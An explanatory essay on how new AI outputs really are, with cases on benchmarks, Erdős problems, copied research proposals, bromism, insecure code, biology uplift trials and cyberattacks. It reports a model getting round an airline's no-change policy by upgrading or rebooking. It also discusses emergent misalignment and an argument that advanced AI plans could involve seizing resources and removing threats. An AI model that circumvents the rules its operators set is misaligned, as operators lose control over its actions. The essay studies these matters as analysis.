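A much simpler method produced a similar surprise in a customer-service test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the model's results on τ²-bench, in which a language model serves simulated customers and must follow a company's written policy. In the airline part, the policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights, the cheapest kind. Some customers asked for a change anyway, and the scoring rubric counted a refusal as the correct response.

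In some of these conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to help. The policy allowed passengers to change cabin, and allowed those in higher cabins to change flights. The model upgraded the customer and then changed the flight, with the option of downgrading again afterwards. In others, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to the customer's distress, and included the words "This is heartbreaking" when one simulated customer had to travel at a different time after a death in the family.

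These solutions counted as failures under the rubric, but Anthropic has described one of them as a better outcome for the user than the expected one. It made a corrected version of the airline test, and scores rose.

| Model | Original airline test | Corrected version | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
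| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

The rise does not measure how often the model used the loopholes, because the corrected version also fixed other faults in the tasks and grading. Such faults were common in the benchmark's first edition. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page counts known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra, the company that makes the test, has since adopted outside corrections, including several from Anthropic, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement.

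### What travellers already knew

The upgrade trick was public years before the test. Randalman (2022), in *Upgrading from Economy Basic to Economy Standard*, a post on a frequent-flyer forum, described a phone call with Air Canada. The agent had explained that a basic ticket allowed no changes, but that the customer could upgrade for about $50 per flight in each direction and then change the date. Randalman called this a "fortuitous loophole" and asked whether it was real. Someone replied that the move was called an "upfare".

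United Airlines sold the same trick as a product. According to the travel-advice site The Points Guy, holders of basic economy tickets could buy a "Switch to Economy" upgrade and then change their flights. On one route, a basic ticket cost $119, a standard ticket $159 and the upgrade $45, so buying the basic ticket and upgrading later cost only $5 more than buying the standard ticket at the start. In AFAR's *United Airlines Is Changing Its Cancellation Policy Again*, a United spokesperson described paying to upgrade as a way to reschedule. Your Mileage May Vary's *United’s New Basic Economy Changes Are Good For Passengers* (2022) dates the basic economy changes to April 2022.

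Anthropic says the public web data used to train Claude Opus 4.5 ran to May 2025, so the model could have learned the trick from text like this, though it may not have. No one has published the probability that a base model assigns to the trick, and the model's reasoning reads as if it worked out the answer from the policy it was given: "Wait—this could be a solution!" None of these travel pieces mentions downgrading again afterwards, so the model may have added that step itself. But whether the model remembered the main idea or derived it, an airline's phone agent had offered it to a customer three years earlier, and the rubric did not account for it.

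In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model completed a faulty security test in a way its testers had not planned, using steps that are ordinary in system administration.

Anthropic then tried a more explicit airline policy, with the stated intent of preventing any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loophole. The policy's writers did not need to know the upgrade route that frequent flyers know, because a rule against an outcome covers every route to it.

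## When a model's result looks new to experts, was it already written down?

The people who wrote the airline test understandably missed a trick that frequent flyers knew, since they were not frequent flyers themselves. Experts can make a similar mistake in their own field. An expert who calls a model's result new has usually compared it with what they remember, and even a very well-read expert remembers only a tiny part of what people have written. Mathematics has some clear examples, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and somebody has to decide what goes on them.

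### A list of open problems

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance disproof, runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős wrote over 1,000 papers and scattered problems through them and his letters. Bloom began the list in 2023, partly because he found it hard to keep track of which problems were already solved.

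In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that this was a serious misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was still useful, and it can be hard to do for an obscure problem.

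Two months later, people made a similar mistake about a proof that a model had written itself. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had been giving batches of open Erdős problems to newer models. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of integers. He wrote that, as far as they knew, this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any person had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

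It is unclear whether the model learned the 1977 argument from its training data or worked out a proof itself. Either way, the old paper doesn't show that the proof was foreseeable. The answer had been in print for 48 years under the name of the man who posed the problem, yet the people who ran and read a website devoted to his problems did not know about it.

In a larger study in January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, Quanta Magazine reports. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so 9 of the 13 problems it resolved (69%) already had an answer in the literature.

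The share of all 700 problems that had old solutions was probably much lower, because the problems a model answers are not a random sample. An already solved problem is easier to answer, since it is clearly within reach and the solution may be in the corpus or turn up in a search. Suppose, for illustration, that 35 of the 700 had forgotten solutions. The team would then have answered 9 of those 35 (26%) but only 4 of the other 665 (0.6%), and old solutions would exist for 5% of the listed problems, compared with more than two thirds of the answered ones. An "open" problem that a model has answered is therefore much more likely to have an old solution than "open" problems in general.

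For some answers, searches have found no precedent. By January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto also had Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, certify that the proof was logically sound. A program like this checks correctness by examining only the proof, so it can't establish that the proof is new, which depends on everything else that anyone has written.

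If a search finds no earlier solution, that is stronger evidence that a result is new when the problem is famous than when it is obscure. So many mathematicians had thought about the unit distance conjecture that a forgotten disproof was hardly possible, but a minor problem may have had a solution that only a few people ever read.

### Fifty machine-written research documents

Research proposals are harder to judge than proofs, because it is less clear when two of them contain the same idea. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked experts to review research proposals, some written by people and 81 by a language model, without telling them which were which. The reviewers rated the model's proposals more novel than the human ones.

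Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume that machine-written documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. All the documents were about computer science, and most were about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Nine of the 13 were doctoral students or recent graduates, and the rest worked in industrial or academic laboratories.

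The researchers examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the code from the earlier study and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. An expert on each of the 12 topics received five proposals and chose three to investigate. The other 14 were examples that creators of such systems had already published as demonstrations. Four came from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

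The experts scored each document for its similarity to work available by April 2024, when the model's training data ended. For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if they disagreed. In four cases, their responses lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach some authors, so the table has two columns of results.

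| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes parts of two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to earlier methods, but no exact match | 16 | |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance; mostly new | 14 | |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | |

The sources' authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had copied their methods or borrowed heavily from them. Including unconfirmed claims raises the count to 18 (36%). None of the documents credited those sources. The share of confirmed cases was no lower among the published examples (5 of 14) than among the new proposals (7 of 36).

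"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the four examples from Si and colleagues, proposed a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper piece by piece, but in different words. For example, it used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed that the method was theirs. The expert reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the match.

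Both groups of reviewers were specialists, so the main difference between them was probably their task. The first group judged whether a proposal seemed new and workable, which they could do from memory. The second had to search for a source. A reader's sense that something is new mostly reflects that reader's q, whereas a search can find papers the reader never saw or has forgotten.

The instruction also creates a bias, since people told to find similarities tend to find them. The confirmation step removes some of this bias. Human researchers also reinvent old methods and rename them, but the experts did not search for the sources of human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that the model borrowed more than people do.

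The sample is also small. Finding 12 confirmed cases in a random sample of 50 documents would be consistent with a true rate of about 14% to 37%, and this sample was not quite random because the experts chose which proposals to examine. The models date from 2024, and later models have solved problems for which nobody can find an earlier solution, so the 24% may be a poor guide to current models. The result is still good evidence that a panel of experts can miss a close match in its own field.

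The finding is about what was already written down, not specifically what the model learned in training. The code starts by retrieving published papers on the topic and giving them to the model, so some of the borrowed methods may have come from those papers rather than the training corpus.

Gupta and Pruthi also found that the proposals were predictable as a group. They converted titles into numbers that represent their meaning, and the machine-written titles were only 76% as spread out as the titles of human papers on the same topics. A very simple statistical classifier correctly distinguished the two kinds of title 94% of the time. A reviewer who reads one proposal can't see this pattern, so each proposal can look original even though the collection is repetitive.

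### Why did the automated checks miss the copies?

The code from Si and colleagues already included a check for copying. It searched an academic database for similar papers and asked the model to compare the proposal with the ten closest. The check removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document that scored a 5 had passed a check of this kind.

To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi made a test with known answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each of 480 papers as a disguised proposal, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do. They then measured how often each model detected the copying.

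| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised copy and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually identified the match when given the original alongside the copy, so the difficulty was in finding the original. GPT-4o's better result from the copy alone is probably due to its having written the copies. Two other tools caught none of the 36 copies they were tested on: Turnitin, which universities use to check students' essays, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning and keyword.

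The value of a clean result depends on how often the check finds a source when there is one. Call that share r, and suppose the check never raises a false alarm. A new idea then always passes, while a copied one passes with probability 1 − r, so a pass multiplies the odds that the idea is new by

1 / (1 − r).

If r is 90%, the odds rise tenfold. With the 51.3% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved using the search engine, they only double.

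The check was far weaker on real proposals. It would discard about 10 out of 1,000. If 7 in 36 of the remaining 990 are copied, the rate the experts found, about 190 copies get through. The check therefore caught at most one copy in twenty, and a pass raised the odds of newness by about 5%. The same formula applies to an expert who doesn't recognise a result. Their surprise is weak evidence that the result is new unless they would have known most of the places where it might have appeared.

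### Searching the corpus itself

Someone who has the training corpus can check an output against it. The simplest way is to take every sequence of, say, eight words in the output and count how many occur anywhere in the corpus. The result depends heavily on the length chosen, because almost every three-word sequence in ordinary prose has occurred before, while almost no fifty-word sequence has unless somebody copied it.

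Surprisal shows roughly where the change comes. If a passage has a surprisal of s bits at a random place in a corpus of N tokens, it should occur there about N × 2^(−s) times. For Llama 3's corpus of 15.6 trillion tokens, the expected count falls below one when s passes 44 bits, or about 15 tokens at 3 bits per token. A longer match is therefore a sign of copying, quotation or a set phrase. But newly worded text, such as the newspaper advice to the orchard owner, usually contains no long match, even when its content is old.

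OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, highlights long, distinctive passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. It also shows the documents that contain them, within seconds. Searching trillions of tokens would be slow without an index, so the tool uses a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, checks which half would contain the phrase, and repeats the process on that half. Even with four trillion positions, this takes only about 42 steps.

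A match between a model's output and its training corpus shows that the words were in the corpus, but not that the model wrote them because of that document. A match also doesn't make the output typical. A model may train on an old paper only once among trillions of tokens and learn almost nothing from it, so p, the probability that the model produces the paper's result, can stay low.

Word counts and OLMoTrace look for identical text, so they can't detect an old idea in new words. They would not match "resonance graph" to "weighted adjacency matrix", for example. Searching by meaning should help in principle, but when Gupta and Pruthi gave OpenScholar the documents whose sources had been confirmed, it returned four or five related papers for each and included the source only once. A more decisive test would be to remove every document containing the idea, retrain the model and see whether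 it still produces the idea. That would be extremely expensive for a large model, and someone would first have to find all those documents, including the ones that express the idea in different words.

These tests also need access to the training corpus. OLMoTrace works because the Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo models, but most leading developers keep theirs private. An outsider can search the public web instead, but it includes pages published after the model was trained and lacks any books, licensed collections and synthetic text that the developer used. If the earliest known source was published after the training data ends, the model can't have learned the idea from that source in training, though it may have found it with a search tool.

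### A disputed discovery in viral DNA

An argument about a biological result in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish whether a finding is new. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later adapted for editing genes.

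Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. The search narrowed more than 200,000 of these enzymes to 3,500 candidate systems, and then to 20 written reports. One report described a known enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria, next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Nobody yet knows what this system does, but Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

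Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had found the repeats earlier. He said the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. The team had also shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

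The dispute grew in October, when CNN covered it in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". However, Recul notes that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

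Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team could not see those conversations. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the session transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognising the repeats as unusual. They link this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general.

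If that is right, Claude could have found the pattern without having read a description of it. The repeats were already in the DNA databases, where anyone could have noticed them. But the transcripts can't rule out that earlier reading made Claude more likely to look closely at this enzyme, or show that the pattern was new to biologists. Bot Mutiny reports that Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

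Other biologists objected to the word "discovery" for a different reason. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. On that view, the result may be new but still be the kind of thing specialists expect to find when they search a large database.

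The system was probably new to the published literature, since nobody has produced an earlier paper, but probably not new to every specialist. Whether Claude's training corpus contained a description of it is a separate question. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show when Mestre's team noticed the repeats, but not whether those drafts reached the corpus. Only Anthropic can search the corpus for them, and a search for matching words could miss a description that used the Copenhagen team's own name for the enzymes, "jumbotrons".

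## How can an ordinary output be dangerous because only experts see the danger?

The biologists who argued over the viral repeats cared whether the finding was new because credit depends on novelty, but novelty matters much less for harm. An output that thousands of people have written before can still hurt somebody, in two different ways.

Sometimes an output is commonplace but wrong for the purpose, and the person relying on it can't see why. Other times it is correct but gives a would-be attacker knowledge that is routine only among a few specialists. Neither case requires information that is absent from the training data, but the two need different overseers. In the first case, the person who follows the bad advice is often both the overseer who missed the problem and the person who gets hurt. In the second, the attacker wants the help, so any objection has to come from the developer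 or whoever wrote the rules.

### Bromide instead of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

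Too much bromide causes bromism, whose symptoms include paranoia and hallucinations. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. His symptoms improved over three weeks in hospital.

Doctors knew bromism well a century ago, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide and bromism may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. It became much rarer after US regulators ended the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989. The man's doctors used a routine laboratory test that can register bromide as chloride, so it reported too much chloride even though he had given chloride up. They needed help from poison-control specialists to diagnose bromism.

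What ChatGPT told him is unknown, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and the report adds that this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide. It said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This was a single answer to the doctors' question, not the man's, from a model that is now long out of date.

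A chemist would find the answer unremarkable, because chloride and bromide are chemically similar and can replace each other in many reactions. In writing about chemistry, p is therefore high. In writing about food it must be close to zero, and the doctors think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. If the man asked about "chloride" and not about seasoning, his wording may have pointed the model to the wrong niche. In that case, he phrased the question in a chemist's terms without knowing enough to notice that the answer was also a chemist's.

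Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when the outlet asked OpenAI about the case, the company pointed to its terms, which say its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man was choosing what to put on his food, so he might not have thought this applied to him.

### Programs that work and are not safe

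One patient's case can't show how often ordinary answers contain a hidden danger. That is easier to study in computer code, because researchers can run thousands of programs and attack each one.

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) cite two early studies with poor results. In one, about 40% of the programs from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were vulnerable. In the other, only 5 of 21 programs from ChatGPT were secure without further prompting. The researchers then tested 32 models, the newest from August 2026. Each model wrote 100 answers to each of 119 small programming tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. Every task involved an operation with a security risk, but the instructions never mentioned security. One test checked whether each program did its job, and another attacked it.

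Newer models wrote safer code than older ones, but even the newer models in every family wrote some code that worked but wasn't secure. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the attack ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the lower rate, someone who accepts ten such functions has about a 75% chance of accepting at least one with a flaw, if the flaws are independent. Most code carries less risk than these tasks, because the benchmark includes only tasks where a security mistake is possible.

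Other recent tests had similar results. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) used the same benchmark with four open-weight models, and 29.2% of the programs that worked failed the attack. *RealSec-bench* (2026) set tasks inside real software projects, where a flaw may depend on how several files fit together. Every model produced code that was both working and secure in fewer than 6% of attempts, though the rate was low partly because some of the code didn't work.

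One of the most persistent flaws is also one of the simplest. Many programs keep a log with one line for each event. If a program copies a visitor's message into the log unchanged, the visitor can include a line break and write a false entry on the new line, such as a record of the administrator logging in at noon. Removing line breaks from the message prevents this. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the flaw in nearly all the working programs, in every family and generation of models. An owner who tests the program by sending "hello" will find "hello" in the log, as expected, so the test won't reveal the flaw.

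The insecure habits probably come from the training corpus. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that models learn both secure and insecure habits from public code. Neither study counted how common each habit is in a corpus, but a comparison between programming languages offers some evidence. A program that accepts a signed digital pass should insist on one particular signing method. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working programs in Go and 71% of those in C failed to do so, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the method before it will read a pass, so ordinary Python code names it. The models seem to have written what is usual in each language, and whether that was safe depended on the library's design.

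An output can be dangerous in this way without surprising the overseer. A developer who asks for a logging function and gets one has seen roughly the expected text, so its surprisal is low under both p and q. But the developer did not foresee that the function lets strangers forge entries, and someone reading the code only for what it does won't notice that. So an output that is both typical and foreseen, which sounds like the safest of the four combinations, can still do harm that only a specialist would have noticed.

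The models could often produce a safe version. When Santos de Moura and colleagues counted fifty attempts at each task instead of one, the gap shrank in every model family, because the models more often produced at least one solution that both worked and was secure. That helps a developer who can tell which solution is secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

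### How much does a web search help?

A developer who is unsure about a function can look it up, and so can a man who is unsure about bromide. But GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, shows that looking things up may help little when the subject is hard.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-choice questions and tried to make them "Google-proof". Other experts in the same field, who had or were pursuing doctorates, answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access.

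Guessing alone would get 25%. If people knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, the outsiders' score of 34% would mean they knew about 12% of the answers, and the experts' 65% would mean they knew about 53%. The outsiders only had to pick the right answer from four options, not foresee it, so their low score is a failure to recognise or verify it.

The gap between experts and non-experts who search online is larger here than it would be for everyday questions, because the question writers tried to make the answers hard to find by searching. Most facts an overseer wants to check are easier to find. But when a model's answer depends on graduate-level science, an hour of searching online is a poor substitute for asking someone in the field.

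Models used to score closer to non-experts than to experts, but they now outperform experts on some science questions. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest 198 questions, and later models have improved substantially. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, on a different set of open-ended chemistry and biology questions, models first matched PhD-level experts in 2024 and have since exceeded them by up to 60%. An overseer without a scientific background may therefore be further behind the model than behind the expert they would have asked for help.

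### Specialist knowledge in new hands

The same scores are worrying if the person asking wants to cause harm. Biologists have worried about this most in virology, where much practical knowledge has stayed among people who work with viruses. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether models have this knowledge. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory problems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on such questions in their own specialties.

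A model's high score does not show that a novice could make use of the model, so several groups have run trials with people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments written and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use the web but no AI, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores available.

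The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people were not using the models as effectively as they could. Some participants may also have received a right answer and failed to recognise it. Safeguards were a smaller obstacle, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Working with real materials was much harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, working without human guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models with the safety filters switched off. The study mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks.

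| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when the researchers planned the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The planners and forecasters had expected models to more than double the success rate. The trial found no significant difference, but it had so few successes that the researchers calculated only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

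There were signs of a modest benefit. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely to succeed) to 2.62.

Two observations help explain why the gain was so small. In one task, the models often gave wrong details. Participants who used them asked for materials sooner than the others but got the right ones no more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. If so, the same inability to spot errors that endangers a trusting user also hinders a novice attacker. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches things that a written explanation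 leaves out.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials elsewhere, which have given mixed results. AISI found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one kind of virology experiment as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a planning exercise in which 20 people used either Reflection's own model or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps a novice. The exercise is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it had only 20 participants, one of them a significant outlier, and Reflection describes it as not statistically significant. Comparing two models is also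 a weak way to measure what either adds to a web search.

### If the knowledge is public, what does a model add?

A model trained on public text can add danger even if it only repeats what anyone could have read, although many people argue otherwise. Secrecy never protected people from advice that harms the person who asks for it. In a chemistry textbook, the exchange of chloride for bromide appears among other reactions, and nobody would take it for a recipe, but a short answer to a question leaves out that context. With insecure code, public information increases the danger. Log forgery has a number and a description in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and an attacker who reads it will know what to try against programs written by every family of models.

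The reply is more plausible for specialist knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues tested something close to it. Their control group had the public web and plenty of time. If being public were enough, that group should have done about as well as the group with models, and it did far worse. Facts can be public and still be scattered over many papers, in a vocabulary that the searcher doesn't know, next to other facts that look equally relevant. A model finds the ones that bear on the question, chooses between them and explains the result in the reader's own terms. An expert friend would do the same, and few people would say that such a friend adds nothing because libraries exist. (Some of the models' knowledge may also have come from sources that aren't on the open web.)

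The reply holds up better for work that needs hands-on skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two large trials and suggests that models may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical work in a laboratory.

A model can quadruple the number of people who have a sound plan without quadrupling the number who carry one out, because the people who need its help with planning may also be worse at the practical work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 novices can work out a sound plan without a model (the figures are invented). They are the most capable of the group, and 20 of them can carry it out. With a model, another 300 get a sound plan, but they have less aptitude for the work and only 6 of them can carry it out. The number of plans rises fourfold, while the number of successes rises by 30%, from 20 to 26.

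The practical barrier gives real protection, at least against novices using mid-2025 models. It gives less protection against someone who already has laboratory skills and lacks only a piece of knowledge from a neighbouring specialty, and trials with novices provide little evidence about such people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing.

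### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

Attacking computers requires no laboratory work, only typed commands, which a model working as an agent can enter itself. If the public-knowledge reply were right anywhere, it should be right about these attacks, because so much about breaking into computers is already on the web.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency's judgement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using software originally made for testing defences, together with cheap open models or resold access to other models. The software was faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without such tools, and it cost little to run at scale. It could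 now find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The number of attacks rose even though nothing in this account is new to the corpus. Organisations had been living with known weaknesses because few attackers had the time to look for them. Once looking took little effort, more attackers could do it. The NCSC adds that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A competent security engineer would therefore have recognised the danger, and the victims were often those who had not acted on such advice.

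Attackers need less skill than they used to, but skill still matters. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an extortion attack called JadePuffer, in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A specialist at the security company Sysdig said that someone with no experience of such crimes could potentially do the same. But the attack was botched. It did not encrypt the victim's data in a way that would allow recovery, which left little reason to pay, and the model may have made up the ransom address. An experienced criminal would presumably have caught both mistakes, unlike a beginner.

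A week after its November assessment, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI has built, which involved breaking into a system with no planted flaw. The two statements are compatible because the November judgement was about attacks that organisations had reported, in which criminals were still getting in through old weaknesses, while the December one was about what the strongest models could do in a test.

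## Does keeping a model close to human text keep it foreseeable?

When a model's behaviour is typical of human text, people can usually understand it afterwards, just as a company that loses data through an old weakness can hire someone who understands what happened. This suggests an argument that staying close to human text also keeps a model foreseeable. A model trained on people's writing doesn't draw its plans at random from everything that could be written down. Its plans use human concepts and language, so people can follow them. If a tactic is typical of human text, somebody already knows it and could have foreseen its use.

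If this is right, developers might keep a model foreseeable by keeping it close to human text, which they can do with formal methods.

### Are a model's plans like random plans?

Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that current methods are on track to produce AI systems whose plans, at least for very ambitious goals, resemble random draws from all possible plans more than the plans of brilliant people. The argument appears in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all the plans that would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. He thinks carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that achieve something so hard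 also involve gathering resources and removing possible threats.

On everyday requests, a model's output is far from random. A hundred tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 250,000 carry about 1,800 bits of surprisal, while a human answer of that length might carry 200. Training has ruled out almost all possible text, and what remains mostly reads like human writing.

Bensinger's claim is about goals nobody has reached, though. No human text describes a successful simulation of a brain, so the training distribution offers little guidance on what a working plan would contain. A model that found such a plan would probably have got much of it from search or from training by reward. The case for typicality therefore weakens as goals get further from what people already do.

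### Human characters or alien drives?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, defend typicality in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a network first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect dangerous behaviour and its causes to "look familiar to humans", with the behaviour coming from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

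Their account can explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made a model broadly malicious. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the user openly asks for insecure code in the training examples, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls the misbehaviour and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

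The familiar cause helped people understand the result afterwards, but it hadn't helped experts foresee it. An overseer who knows the persona account should predict better next time, but because they understand more about how training changes a model rather than because the model's output is typical.

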